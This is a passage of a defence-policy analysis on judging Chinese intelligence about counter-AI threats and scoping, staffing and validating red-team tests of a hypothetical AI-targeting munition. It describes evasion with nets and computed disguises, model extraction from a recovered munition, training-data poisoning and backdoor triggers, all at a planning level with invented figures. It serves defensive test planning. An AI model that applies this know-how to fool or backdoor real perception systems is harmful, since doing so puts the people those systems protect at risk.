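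A paper that calls for attacks on an opponent's military AI is weak evidence that the author's country is ready to carry them out. *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, from a Taiwanese navy journal, urges Taiwan's navy to use data pollution and decoys against the AI that the PLA uses to plan battles. *Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021), a student paper by an American major, argues that the United States should invest in attacks on specific machine-learning algorithms. Few people would conclude from these papers that Taiwan or the United States has such weapons ready, and analysts should read a Chinese major's paper the same way.

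Academic research ranks last as evidence of intent, because scientists everywhere publish attacks on models, often to improve defences. It can rank higher as evidence of capability. If a Chinese university used a disguise to defeat a vehicle detector outdoors and published enough detail for others to repeat the experiment, that would be stronger evidence of skill than newspaper articles. It would not show whether China's army could produce the disguise in quantity or keep it working in mud.

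Commercial software raises a similar problem. The Chinese company RealAI sells a product that automatically builds test cases meant to fool a model, so customers can see how well their own models resist them. Defense One argues that such tools also improve the skills needed to attack an opponent. That is plausible, and it applies equally to the many similar Western tools.

### Simple deception or computed attacks

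The evidence is consistent with two quite different expectations about what the example munition would face. The enemy might rely on cheap deception and jamming, such as decoys, nets, smoke and radio noise, which require little or no knowledge of the munition's software. Or it might use computed attacks, in which engineers use the perception model, or a close copy of it, to search by computer for something the model gets wrong.

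The first argument for simple deception is that the PLA has practised it and can already buy the equipment. Such equipment also works against more than one kind of threat. A net that hides a launcher's heat can hide it from a perception model, an older heat-seeking missile or a human observer, so an army that doesn't know which weapons it will face has good reason to prefer it. Experience in Ukraine is consistent with this. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), reviewing Chinese lessons from drone warfare there, reports support for layered defences that include electronic warfare. The Pentagon also judges that China is probably developing jammers to target radar satellites, which would deny an opponent's software the images it needs to classify a launcher.

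Those who expect computed attacks can point out that PLA researchers name them and that China has the engineers to carry them out. China may also have the access, since Chinese state hackers have broken into the networks of US space and defence organisations, according to the Department of War. This does not prove that anyone has stolen a perception model, but a state that had stolen one could study it at leisure. A computed attack might also do damage that a net cannot, because it might make the munition mistake a bus for a launcher, whereas a net mostly makes it miss a launcher.

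A backdoor could stay hidden for years and cost almost nothing to trigger, which appeals to American writers. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* proposes secretly corrupting the training data of US adversaries so that, for example, their drones misidentify American equipment.

Much of the disagreement is about how long a computed attack would keep working. The earlier calculation of the example munition's critical intelligence parameter used two invented disguises, one that works 40% of the time and one that works 80% of the time. If the first is an ordinary net and the second is a computed pattern, the enemy would have to cover 42 of its 120 launchers with nets to push the munition past its limit, but only 21 with the pattern.

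Now suppose the contractor retrains the model. If the pattern's success rate falls to 10%, the pattern can no longer push the munition past its limit, while the nets would be as much of a problem as before if they still worked 40% of the time. But if the pattern's success rate falls only to 60%, the enemy would need it on 27 launchers, still far fewer than with nets. A computed attack is therefore worth developing if it still works against new versions of the model, or if the contractor can't issue new versions quickly in wartime. Reading Chinese journals can't settle whether either condition holds, but the munition's owner can at least test both.

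Probasco and colleagues found a PLA request for software to recognise camouflaged people. A military with a model that detects camouflaged targets could also use it to improve its own camouflage, by testing several nets against the model and issuing the one that hid a launcher best. This would be less precise than an attack computed against the example munition itself, but it would need no stolen files and may be the most likely method in the long run. There is no public evidence that the PLA does this, but it would be a natural use of the software.

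Based on public evidence, China seems more likely to use simple deception than computed attacks in the near future. The PLA trains for simple deception, Chinese companies sell the equipment, and it works without secret knowledge. The evidence for computed attacks consists mostly of descriptions of what could be done. However, the public record would look roughly the same if China had a good computed attack and were keeping it secret.

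### Why the intelligence is thin

Intelligence agencies are good at counting things that can be photographed. In its 2025 report, the Pentagon put China's nuclear stockpile in the low 600s, counted more than 500 Chinese satellites capable of surveillance, and estimated that China had loaded more than 100 missile silos in three fields. But a group working on attacks against perception models might consist of a few dozen people with rented computers in an ordinary office, which would look like any other software company in overhead images.

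Tests of ways to defeat military AI are also easier to hide than tests of anti-satellite weapons. When China destroyed one of its satellites in 2007, it created thousands of pieces of debris that other countries could track. By contrast, engineers can test a disguise indoors against a copy of the AI model, and the final outdoor trial may need only one vehicle and enough cloud to block satellite cameras.

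A state has a strong reason not to use its best attack on an AI-enabled weapon before a war, because the weapon's owner could retrain the model after seeing it. Analysts therefore tend to see the simple tricks that a state doesn't mind revealing and miss the valuable ones it is saving. This skews the public evidence towards simple deception by an unknown amount. However, an attack that nobody has seen may not exist, and an analyst who treats a lack of evidence as a sign of a hidden program can never be proved wrong.

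Analysts can also introduce error through mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary thinks and works as they do. An American analyst who knows the machine-learning literature, and has read proposals like Strom's, may see a few lines about backdoors in a Chinese journal and picture the program that an American laboratory would build, when the PLA may have assigned the problem to its camouflage engineers. An analyst who has spent a career on camouflage could make the opposite mistake and overlook an attack that involves no physical disguise. One partial remedy is to ask what the adversary's organisations, budgets and training would make easy for it, and to have someone from another specialty read the draft.

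Open sources may also become less trustworthy. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, warns that Chinese counterintelligence could use generative AI to mislead Western analysts with convincing false material. A fake journal article about a counter-AI breakthrough would cost little to produce and might lead a rival to spend years defending against a method that doesn't exist. Real articles can mislead too, if editors choose them with foreign readers in mind.

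Finally, public assessments don't cover as much of the future as weapons planners must consider. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) focuses on threats in the next year, but the planners of the example munition need a forecast for 2040.

### How an analyst would word a finding

Because the evidence is uneven, and analysts can judge something likely on poor evidence, a test planner needs to know both how likely a finding is and how well supported it is. US intelligence analysts use words such as "probably" for likelihood and a confidence level of low, moderate or high for the quality of the basis for a judgment. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for their analysis, equates "probably" with a chance of about 55% to 80% and "almost certainly" with 95% to 99%. It also tells analysts not to put a likelihood and a confidence level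 in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

The public report on China often gives only how likely a claim is to be true. For example, officials wrote, without a source or a confidence level, that China "probably is developing jammers" aimed at radar satellites. A reader can't tell whether that judgment rests on a captured document or an educated guess.

A careless analyst might write of the example munition that "China is developing the ability to defeat AI-enabled munitions". The statement would be true if a factory were turning out thousands of tested nets, and arguably also true if two officers had written an article. A more useful version, based only on the public evidence and invented for illustration, might read:

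> In a major conflict, China would probably use decoys and multispectral camouflage against munitions that identify targets with cameras and infrared sensors. We have moderate confidence in this judgment, which rests on one exercise, commentary in the official military press and products that Chinese companies advertise. We do not know how many of these products the PLA owns. We have no evidence of how well they would work against this munition's current perception model.

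The first sentence is about intent and gives a likelihood. The second gives the confidence level and the reasons for it, so a planner who distrusts accounts of Chinese exercises can give the judgment less weight. The last two state what information is missing on resources and capability, because a careless reader would otherwise assume either the worst case or no threat.

A finding that China had a working computed attack on the munition would deserve low confidence at best, because the public evidence consists of lists of techniques and general skill in AI. That confidence would rise quickly with strong evidence, such as a recovered camouflage net printed with a pattern that fooled only one version of the model, or a Chinese request for bids to test a coating against a named American seeker.

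## Turning the threat assessment into a scope for the red team

The program's test planners turn the VOLT report into a scope, a short document that lists which attacks the red team will attempt, which enemy it will imitate in each, and what it will leave out. The team can't work directly from the report because it has only a few weeks, and the report on the example munition would cover threats over many years, most of them unrelated to machine learning.

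To set the scope, the planners carry out a mission-based risk assessment, which links threats and weak points to mission functions. DoD's manual on survivability testing, DoDM 5000.99, requires one. The planners must use intelligence and input from the weapon's users, maintainers, developers and engineers. They can gather it in a cyber table-top, which *Cyber Table Top Methodology in Test and Evaluation* (2021) describes as a discussion-based exercise resembling a wargame. Participants talk through possible attacks and work out how each would affect the mission. The Pentagon still supports the method and issued a new edition of the *DoW Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) in March. Because the method is meant for cyberattacks, the munition's planners would need to invite someone who knows camouflage, or they would probably list only cyberattacks.

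### From the mission to a list of attacks

The planners start with the mission and break it into functions. The example munition has to find a launcher, label it correctly, decide to strike, hit it, and come down on empty ground if it finds nothing. Machine learning does only the finding and labelling, but the decision software acts on the results, so an enemy who controls the results also controls the decision. Coming down on empty ground is easy to forget because it destroys nothing, but if the planners leave it out, an attack that makes the munition strike a bus instead will not appear to harm the mission.

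Next, they list the ways an enemy could reach each AI component. An enemy can affect what the sensors detect by changing how a vehicle looks or how much heat it gives off, and can reach the model through a recovered dud or stolen files. The training data has more entry points: the pictures of enemy vehicles, the people and software that label those pictures, and any public vision model the contractor started from.

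Official checklists give limited help here. The table of possible attack targets in DoDM 5000.99 has two lines on AI, one on attacks such as data poisoning and one on "altered analytics and other attacks". The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual for cyber tests during development, adds poisoning of model parameters and model extraction. Neither document's AI entries mention physical disguise. The planners should also read the separate entries on software factories and supply chains, which describe the training pipeline better than the AI entries.

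The planners then match each way into the munition to the threats in the VOLT report. Nets match the sensors, and espionage against the contractor matches the training pipeline. If the report describes deepfakes aimed at commanders, the planners can drop them, because deepfakes have no way into the munition. A way in that matches no threat should stay on the list, because the report may have missed a threat. For such cases, DoDM 5000.99 says planners should consider "categories or families of threats" when they lack details of specific systems. One family might be anything a crew can fit in half an hour that changes a vehicle's heat signature, which would include nets that nobody has photographed yet. The manual uses "should" here but "must" in most of the surrounding requirements, so a hurried program could skip this step.

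### Ranking by mission effect

The planners rank the remaining attacks by how much harm each would do to the mission. Suppose analysts think the enemy could fit nets to 60 of its 120 launchers, and that the nets would work 40% of the time. The munition would then fail on 21% of launchers, which is over its limit of 15%. Suppose also that an enemy with a backdoor could put a cheap trigger on all 120 launchers, and that the trigger would work 95% of the time. The munition would then fail on 95% of them. (All these numbers are invented.)

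The backdoor would do far more harm than the nets but is much less likely, so a planner might rank the attacks by multiplying the failures each one adds by its probability. The nets add 19 percentage points to the munition's ordinary failure rate of 2%, so at a probability of 70% they score 13.3. The backdoor adds 93 points, but at a probability of 5% it scores about 4.7 and now ranks below the nets.

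However, the backdoor would come first if its probability were above about 14%. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, "very unlikely" covers 5% to 20%, so an analyst could call the backdoor "very unlikely" whichever attack should come first. The evidence on counter-AI is too thin for anyone to estimate the probability precisely enough to settle the order.

Planners can avoid this problem by choosing one attack for its likelihood and another for its harm, then including both in the test, so that nobody has to weigh likelihood against harm. DoDM 5000.99 takes this approach by requiring operational test agencies to represent an adversary's "most likely and most dangerous validated courses of action".

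The word "validated" narrows the choice, though. Suppose the munition's VOLT report covers the study of captured weapons but not poisoning. The most dangerous validated course would be a disguise computed with the help of a captured munition, even though a backdoor planted by poisoning would do more harm. The Department of War's 2026 manual also calls for the most likely and most dangerous courses, but it omits the word "validated" and tells teams to use open and commercial sources as well as government intelligence. The manual applies only to cyber tests during development, but the munition's planners could still borrow the approach, as long as the scope shows which attacks are based on validated intelligence.

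### Setting the terms of each attack

For each attack on the list, the planners specify the adversary, access level, goal and limits. The adversary needs to be more specific than a country, because a launcher crew and a state laboratory in the same country have very different skills and equipment.

The access level needs similar care. For cyber tests, DoDM 5000.99 lists three levels of starting access for an attacker: none, remote only, or both physical and remote. The list omits physical access alone, which is roughly what an enemy has after picking up a dud. The munition's test planners would have to add it.

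The red team's goal should refer to the mission. "Fool the model" is too easy, because a competent team with enough attempts can nearly always find some picture that a model misreads. The planners can set the goal by reversing the calculation of the critical intelligence parameter. They start from the share of launchers the enemy could disguise and find how often the disguise must work to push the munition past its 15% limit. With nets on half the launchers, the red team succeeds if the nets work more than 28% of the time. If the enemy could make an elaborate printed disguise for only 30 launchers, a quarter of the total, the disguise would have to work more than 54% of the time.

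Limits on the red team keep its attack within what the enemy could do. They cover materials, time, the number of attempts, and what the launcher must still be able to do afterwards. Without the last limit, the team could defeat the munition by burying the launcher, even though a buried launcher can't fire.

### What the manuals require and whether they still apply

DoDM 5000.101, DoD's manual on testing AI-enabled systems, requires tests of all four kinds of attack described earlier, so planners can't drop poisoning just because it ranks low. But the manual sets no minimum for any of the four, so a program could probably comply with one perfunctory poisoning test.

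DoDM 5000.101's exclusion of generative AI and reinforcement learning does not affect the munition's perception model. If the contractor later added a language model to brief the aircrew, that part would fall outside the manual, though DoDM 5000.99 would still cover the weapon as a whole. The manual allows synthetic training data, but if the contractor uses generative AI to make some of the training pictures, it is unclear whether testers must examine the software that produced them. The planners should include that software among the possible routes of attack, since the exclusion does not mean that DoD considers the technology safe.

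DoD issued both manuals in December 2024 under *DoDI 5000.98* (2024). In March 2026, DOT&E promised in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) to "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) had already recommended policy changes, and DoD told GAO it planned to revise its weapons-testing policies by the end of 2026. GAO mostly recommended involving testers earlier and testing in repeated rounds, so a revision that followed its recommendations closely might leave the risk assessment largely unchanged.

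Both manuals were still in force in July 2026. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, an official list that includes changes up to July 10, shows no amendment to either. A Department of War instruction on testing cyber capabilities, issued the same month, still directs testers to follow DoDM 5000.99. Either manual could be replaced at any time, so a scope should give the date of the edition it follows.

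Outside checks on whether programs follow the manuals have weakened. The oversight list had 173 programs in May 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to DOT&E. The office then removed 90 of them, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Some had been canceled or merged, and officials decided that others no longer needed oversight. The manuals still apply to a program that leaves the list, but DOT&E no longer has to approve its test plans. GAO also reported in 2026 that DOT&E staff feared the services could use the middle tier route to avoid some operational and live fire testing.

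### Emulation or free attack

The planners also have to decide how closely the team should imitate the enemy. In strict threat emulation, the team uses only the methods, knowledge and materials that the assessment attributes to the enemy. In a free attack, it tries anything that might work.

Emulation produces results that are hard to dismiss, and it directs repairs towards weaknesses an enemy is likely to use. It also stops machine-learning specialists from choosing the attacks they know best, since they tend to compute a sophisticated attack when the real enemy would hang up a net. But a team that only emulates can't discover attacks the analysts did not foresee. This matters especially for counter-AI, because there is so little intelligence on it.

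A red team with no limits on its attacks finds more weaknesses, partly because it can use advantages a real enemy may lack. If it has the model's parameters, it will usually break the model, and the contractor can reasonably reply that no enemy has them. Fixing every weakness it finds could also use up money needed for more urgent repairs. But a program that is behind schedule has a reason to dismiss findings as unrealistic. An attack that requires stolen files today might require only a recovered dud after the enemy has studied the munition for five years.

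Existing rules allow both approaches. DoDM 5000.99 requires validated courses of action, but for cyber tests it also requires "freedom of exploration" unless safety, law or the test plan limits it. The last exception is broad, because whoever writes the plan can remove that freedom. The Department of War requires risk assessments for cyber tests to "inform, and not limit" future testing, and plans to define how freely the team may move through a system and adapt to what it finds. Neither rule clearly covers someone experimenting with nets on a launcher, so the munition's planners would have to write that freedom into their own plan.

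The simplest way to combine emulation with less restricted testing is to start with emulation, giving the red team only what the enemy would have. When the time set aside for that ends, the planners relax one limit at a time, perhaps allowing better materials, then revealing the model's architecture, then its parameters. Emulation has to come first because people who have read the model's files can't forget what they learned. If the munition resists every disguise until the team receives the parameters, the buyer learns roughly what an enemy would need. The contractor can still call the attack unrealistic, but must argue that no enemy will obtain the parameters, a claim that counterintelligence staff can examine.

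The red team improves with practice, so a late success may owe as much to experience as to the extra information. If the program can afford a second group, giving that group the full files from the start would help separate the two effects.

The program manager and the test agency should agree before the test on how they will treat each result, so that they don't start arguing about whether an attack was realistic once they know whom the answer would help. They might count an emulated attack that pushes the munition past its limit as a failure to meet the requirement. If a free attack did the same, the program would have to ask the intelligence agencies whether any adversary could reproduce it. If one could, or if the agencies could not tell, the attack would go into the next scope.

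### A one-page scope for the example munition

Everything in this scope is invented, including the contents of the VOLT report. The team has five people for eight weeks, or 40 person-weeks, and records computing, money and the number of attempts separately.

The red team's question is whether a peer state can make the munition fail on more than 15% of launchers, or make it strike a protected vehicle such as a bus.

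**Weapon:** Production-standard munition with version 3 of the perception model.

**Threat basis:** VOLT report updated in 2028, for a test in 2029.

| Attack and basis | Adversary and access level | Goal | Limits | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion with nets and decoys. Most likely course in the VOLT report. | Launcher crews who have seen the munition in combat. Black-box. | Munition fails on more than 28% of launchers with nets. | Nets for 60 launchers. Materials already on sale. Crew fits them in 30 minutes, and the launcher can still drive and fire. | 10 |
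| Interrogation and extraction, leading to a computed disguise. Most dangerous validated course. | State laboratory with one recovered munition. Gray-box: hardware and part of the memory, but no training data. | Munition fails on more than 54% of launchers with the disguise. | Disguises for 30 launchers. No contractor files. Same rules for fitting, driving and firing. | 14 |
| Poisoning. Not in the VOLT report, but DoDM 5000.101 requires it. | Intelligence service that can influence some training pictures. Gray-box: knows which pictures the contractor collects, but cannot see the model. | New model version passes the contractor's usual tests but fails on more than 15% of launchers with a chosen marking. | Team works on a copy of the training pipeline and alters at most 1% of the pictures. | 6 |
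| Free attack. Looks for threats the report did not foresee. | No particular adversary. Ends with white-box access. | Any attack that makes the munition miss a launcher or strike a protected vehicle. | Safety and law. Planners relax the other limits one at a time. | 10 |

The planners left out the following attacks and conditions. The munition may still be vulnerable to any of them.

- **Jamming of satellite navigation.** Another team covers it in the electronic warfare test. Nobody will test jamming and disguise together.
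- **Lasers that dazzle the camera.** They could injure aircrew over an open range. A laboratory will test the camera alone, so the effect on the whole munition remains unknown.
- **Breaking into the contractor's network.** A certified cyber red team does this separately. The last stage of the free attack assumes that the enemy already has the files.
- **Snow.** The range has none during the eight weeks, and a second range would cost too much. The results will not apply to winter.
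- **Disguises forecast for 2040.** The VOLT report does not describe them in enough detail for anyone to build them. The planners will look again when the intelligence center updates it.

How to divide the 40 person-weeks is a judgment, and another planner could fairly dispute it. The computed disguise gets the largest share because the team has to study the munition before it can design anything. Poisoning gets the smallest because the VOLT report describes no adversary who does it, which is a weak reason because poisoning is so hard to observe. If the team finished the nets early, the spare time would be best spent on poisoning.

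The 15% goal for poisoning is much lower than the other two because an enemy could put a simple marking on all 120 launchers.

### How scoping goes wrong

An outdated assessment can lead planners to leave an important attack out of the test. Suppose the planners had used an older VOLT report in which the enemy had nets for only 12 launchers. Even if those nets worked every time, the munition would fail on only 11.8% of launchers, so the planners could reasonably have dropped nets from the scope. If the enemy had enough nets for 60 launchers by the time of the test, the planners would have left out its most likely attack.

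DoDM 5000.99 requires planners to update the risk assessment at each acquisition decision, and afterwards as the threat, weapon or mission changes. An update helps little if it still relies on the old VOLT report. Measuring how often the nets work, even when the enemy seems to have too few to matter, partly solves this problem. Planners can then recalculate the munition's failure rate for any number of nets without another test, though they would still need a new test if the enemy adopted a different kind of net.

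A scope can also go wrong when someone reads "not observed" as "not possible". For example, an analyst writes that the agencies have not observed the enemy testing disguises against perception models. A planner shortens this to "no known threat" in the risk assessment. A colleague reads that entry and leaves the attack out of the scope, unaware that the entry was based only on a lack of observed testing.

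A lack of observations is stronger evidence against a program's existence when the agencies were more likely to detect it. Suppose, for illustration, that analysts first put the chance that the enemy has a certain program at 40%. If the program involved missile flights that the agencies would detect 95% of the time, seeing nothing would lower the chance to about 3%. If it involved a few software engineers whom the agencies would detect only 30% of the time, seeing nothing would lower it only to about 32%. Planners can guard against misreading a lack of observations by copying the analyst's exact words into the scope and asking how likely the agencies were to notice such a program.

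Exclusions for cost or safety are sometimes unavoidable. DOT&E accepts that live operational testing across all combat scenarios "is simply not feasible". But a program may use cost as an excuse to skip a test it expects to fail. For cyber tests during development, the Department of War forbids plans from excluding a component because it has known weaknesses or because the team knows it will fail. The munition's planners would do well to adopt the same rule. If the contractor already knew that the perception model did badly in snow, leaving out snow to save money would look suspicious.

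Safety concerns are usually a reason to move a test to a safer setting rather than cancel it. The same manual directs teams to use a cyber range when an attack on a live system would be too risky, and to combine software checks and simulation data when they cannot safely test everything together. DoDM 5000.99 requires test plans to describe their limitations and propose ways to reduce them. For the laser test, the laboratory could record the dazzled camera's output and feed it to a complete munition on a bench. This would avoid endangering aircrew and help show whether the munition can label a launcher correctly using only its infrared sensor.

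## Building and validating the stand-in for the adversary

The scope gives the red team an enemy to imitate, but the team rarely has that enemy's real equipment. It instead uses threat surrogates, which are equipment, software or models that stand in for an adversary's capability. A surrogate weaker than the real thing will make the weapon look safer than it is, and a stronger one may lead the program to pay for repairs it doesn't need. DoD's process for checking surrogates works fairly well for radars and jammers, because engineers can observe or capture them. It works much less well for counter-AI, where the capability is mostly the skill of a few people.

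### How testers check a surrogate

DoD's instruction on modeling and simulation (2024) separates three steps. Verification establishes whether the builders made what they designed. Validation establishes how accurately the model or simulation represents the real world for its intended use. Accreditation officially certifies that it is acceptable for that use. DOT&E's older guide, *M&S for Test and Evaluation*, illustrates the first two steps with a model meant to add two numbers. Verification confirms that the model adds them, and validation confirms that the sum is correct.

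Suppose the example munition's testers need a stand-in for an enemy camouflage net. (All the figures for the net are invented.) To the infrared sensor, an uncovered launcher looks 10 degrees warmer than the ground. Intelligence analysts estimate that the net cuts the difference to 2 degrees, and they are fairly sure the true figure is between 1 and 3. A manufacturer makes a net to match, and engineers verify that it follows the design. They then hang it over a warm vehicle and measure a difference of 2.1 degrees. The validation report records the 0.1-degree gap between the stand-in and the estimate, and the much larger uncertainty in the estimate.

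DIA has the final say on whether a model of foreign forces is valid. According to the older guide, DOT&E approves the validation reports through TETRA, the office it runs jointly with DIA, and the operational test agency then accredits the surrogate for its own test. Each accreditation covers one use. If another program had already accredited the net for testing a heat-seeking missile, the munition's testers would still need a new accreditation, because the munition also has a camera, which makes the net's colour matter.

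DoD's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) requires testers to estimate two kinds of uncertainty. Statistical uncertainty shrinks with more trials. If the munition fails on 160 of 400 launchers under the stand-in net, the observed failure rate is 40% and the true rate is probably between 35% and 45%. Systematic uncertainty comes from a constant error of unknown size, such as one caused by a difference between the stand-in and the real net, and more trials don't reduce it.

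The testers can find out how much the systematic uncertainty matters by making two more nets, one for each end of the analysts' range. Suppose the munition fails on 52% of launchers under the 1-degree net and on 26% under the 3-degree net. With nets on half the enemy's launchers, its overall failure rate would be 27% in the first case and 14% in the second. The munition could therefore meet its required limit of 15% or miss it badly, depending on a figure the analysts do not know. Capturing a real net would settle the matter, but making the stand-in more precisely would not.

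DoD also forbids testers from validating a model with the data they used to build it. If the analysts have six thermal pictures of the real net and the designers use all six, none remain for validation. Testers who have no live data can vary the assumptions, compare the model with a more detailed one, or ask experts to review it, but DoD warns that the lack of live data may sometimes rule out accreditation. In a 2016 memorandum that the manual replaced, DOT&E called it "extremely dangerous" to apply a model under conditions that differ greatly from those of its validation. For example, a net that engineers measured in a dry desert may behave quite differently in a wet forest.

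### TETRA's work in fiscal 2025

DOT&E reports that TETRA oversaw 14 validation efforts in fiscal 2025, including work for the F-35 fighter and the B-21 bomber. TETRA finished 10 models of radio-frequency threats, 10 of infrared or optical threats, and more than 50 detailed models that can respond to electronic warfare during a test. DOT&E and TETRA also delivered 30 new threat systems to test sites. TETRA's database covers about 3,380 threats and describes more than 2,000 surrogates, targets, models and pieces of foreign equipment.

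Real equipment is the best basis for a surrogate. TETRA gives the intelligence agencies a ranked list of the foreign systems that testers need, and drew up a top 50 for fiscal 2026. Testers can use a captured system directly or take it apart to learn how to build a copy. When they have no captured system, TETRA supplies intelligence on the foreign system's characteristics.

Even for conventional threats, there are far fewer validated models and realistic replicas than testers need. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* warns that peer competitors are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can develop validated models of them. Recent programs in shipboard electronic warfare had only two validated threat models available for operational testing. Test ranges also need more replica vehicles with the coatings, camouflage and decoys that enemy operators typically use. That shortage would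 directly affect tests of the example munition, because a poor replica of a launcher remains a poor surrogate even under a good camouflage net.

TETRA's work on AI mostly concerns adversary systems that use it. The office researched 38 projects on AI-enabled electronic warfare, wrote 19 reports, and continued developing models of threats that use AI. The closest thing to counter-AI was a plan to test an autonomous Army vehicle. The Pentagon's Center for Countermeasures found that it could imitate an enemy's use of lasers to degrade the vehicle's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with light. But such a laser is closer to a jammer than to a computed disguise, because it acts on the sensor regardless of what software interprets the signal, and engineers can measure its power and wavelength.

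TETRA is also setting up a board on AI, based on two existing boards where intelligence staff, testers, companies and academics review threats and plan which models to build. The new board would be a sensible place to start work on counter-AI surrogates, though DOT&E does not say which threats it will cover.

### Why a radar is easier to copy than a skill

A radar has to transmit to work, so an aircraft or satellite can record its frequency, power and pulse pattern from a distance. Physics also limits what a radar can do, and DoD sometimes lets testers use physical laws to extend a result to conditions for which they have no data. A radar's power and frequency range are the same whichever aircraft it is tracking, so engineers can measure them once and use the results for many programs.

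The state laboratory in the munition's scope is much harder to measure. Its capability consists of people who are good at finding a model's mistakes, the data they have collected, and their copy of the munition's perception model. None of this emits a signal. If US forces captured one of the laboratory's printed disguises, engineers could measure the fabric exactly and test how often it fools version 3 of the perception model. They still would not know how many designs failed before that one, or what the laboratory could design against version 4.

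DoD calls what is missing a referent, "a codified body of knowledge about something being modeled or simulated". For a radar, the referent might be a file of recorded signals and measurements from a captured set. For a foreign laboratory's skill, it might be little more than some published papers, because there is so little intelligence on counter-AI.

This difficulty affects only some of the things an enemy might use against AI. An ordinary net has a referent even when the enemy uses it to fool a perception model. A jammer that uses AI to adapt during combat may lack a good one, even though it is radio hardware, because earlier recordings show only how it behaved when they were made.

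Without a referent, the validation report cannot state how closely the red team matches the enemy. Suppose, again with invented results, that the team's computed disguise works 30% of the time and the enemy could make it for a quarter of its launchers. The munition would then fail on 9% of launchers overall, well within its limit. But if a second team with the same hardware, time and rules produced a disguise that worked 60% of the time, the failure rate would be 16.5%, which is over the limit. Using two teams would at least show the buyer how much the failure rate depends on who is attacking. Close agreement would be less informative, since two American teams have probably read the same papers, and a foreign laboratory may work differently from both.

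### What can still be checked

When data are scarce, DoD allows testers to break a model into parts and validate the parts and the connections between them. The munition's testers could do the same with the imitation laboratory.

The printed material is the easiest part to check. Engineers can measure the disguise's colours and heat as they measured the net, and check that the finished fabric matches the computer design. They can also ask analysts whether the enemy's industry could print enough of it for 30 launchers, since a disguise that depends on fabric from a single American company would not be a fair imitation.

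Testers can often get white-box access, and DoD also wants them to have access to the contractor's computing environment. The test organisation must keep almost all of this from the staff designing the disguise, because the enemy they are imitating has only one recovered munition. Access logs record which files a team member opened, but not what that person remembers from an earlier job with the contractor.

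The instruction on cyber red teams requires them to let US Cyber Command and DOT&E see the evidence behind their tool kits on request. DoD mainly wants to know that the tools are safe and reliable on its networks, but the munition's testers could use similar records to judge whether an enemy could have the same software. That judgment is easy if the team downloaded a published tool, but if a national laboratory wrote the tool for its own use, someone has to judge whether a foreign laboratory could have written something similar.

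The test record should include how much computing power the stand-in uses, which is easy to measure. Setting a limit is harder, because analysts may not know what computers the adversary's laboratory has, and a peer state can usually find more for a project it cares about. A tight limit might only make the stand-in weaker than the adversary.

Testers can also measure how closely the team's copy of the perception model matches the real one. Someone with access to the real model could show both models 1,000 pictures that the team did not use to build its copy. If both gave the same label to 820 of them, the agreement would be 82%. If the team failed, a later reader could then tell whether it had used a good copy or a bad one. Nobody could make the same measurement for the enemy's copy.

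These checks don't cover the team's skill, which only expert review can assess. That review is weak evidence, because the experts have probably never seen the foreign laboratory's work either. An honest report would state that the fabric was validated, that the team's access and tools were confirmed, and that its skill was not validated. The test agency might then be unable to accredit the team as a stand-in for that laboratory, but it could still approve a narrower use, such as testing whether competent specialists with one recovered munition can defeat version 3.

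### Who may play the adversary

DoD's January 2024 instruction requires a cyber red team that attacks across the department's networks to have both a certificate from the National Security Agency (NSA) and accreditation from Cyber Command. Members can be military, civilian or contractors. To certify a team, the NSA evaluates how well it emulates cyber adversaries and whether it can do so with little risk to the networks. The instruction also covers weapon systems and radio links, so a certified team could attack the munition's data link.

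Testers do not need that certificate to hang a net over a launcher. The Army's Threat Systems Management Office, which supplies threat surrogates and emulation for tests, is a more natural choice for nets and decoys. In fiscal 2025, TETRA arranged for the office to brief DOT&E on its available equipment to help officials choose surrogates.

Designing a computed disguise requires machine-learning researchers, many of whom work in laboratories or companies. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes a plan for a team that combined military operators, other government staff, companies, and research centers funded by the government or affiliated with universities. The munition's own contractor knows the perception model best but has a reason not to break it. The Department of War requires teams that run cyber tests during development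 to be independent of the system's developers, and the same rule would make sense here. A rival company might be biased toward breaking the model, particularly if it hoped to sell the repair.

The munition's five-person team might therefore include an Army camouflage specialist, an engineer who knows infrared sensors, two machine-learning researchers from a national laboratory, and an operator from a certified cyber red team. If the researchers had to work on the department's networks, they might not need to certify their whole laboratory, because the 2024 instruction requires the NSA to address standards for outsiders who join certified teams.

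Finding these people may be harder than getting permission to use them. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, which covers fiscal 2023, reports that red teams had lost many of their experienced operators over several years and would need many years to recover. In its fiscal 2025 account of test resources, DOT&E asked for more trained red teams and more expertise in several areas, including the use of AI in cyberattack and defence.

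### Certifying an AI red team

In March 2025, Bastian, who managed DARPA's SABER program, told prospective bidders that no DoD organisation had proper guidelines to certify, accredit and employ AI red teams. He also said that adequate tools, tactics and test grounds were lacking.

The point about test grounds seems to conflict with what DOT&E reported for fiscal 2023. By then its staff had arranged for a permanent range environment that could host assessments of AI, and they were working with the Pentagon's AI office to get models for red teams to practise on. They were still identifying the tools and methods the teams would need. Both accounts may be right, because Bastian wanted somewhere to combine physical, cyber and digital attacks, and a range built for network exercises might not have room for physical tests such as hiding a launcher under a net.

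Officials have worked on related guidance since Bastian's talk. In July 2025, CSIAC, a Pentagon information center for cybersecurity, listed an online appendix on cyber developmental testing of AI-enabled systems as due that August (CSIAC, 2025). The Department of War's February 2026 manual on such testing requires teams to qualify under the existing cyber red team instruction where it applies, and requires each military service and agency to set its own training standards and certification requirements for the people who run these tests. A service could use that authority to write a standard for AI red teams, at least for cyber tests.

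A program manager who is offered an "AI red team" should therefore ask which standard it meets, and may need to test the team directly. For example, an examiner could plant backdoors in 10 of 20 models, then count how many the team finds and how many clean models it wrongly flags. This would measure the team's competence but not its resemblance to a particular enemy. A team that found all 10 backdoors might still be bad at imitating a launcher crew that has a net and half an hour to work with.

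### When the red team cannot see the best intelligence

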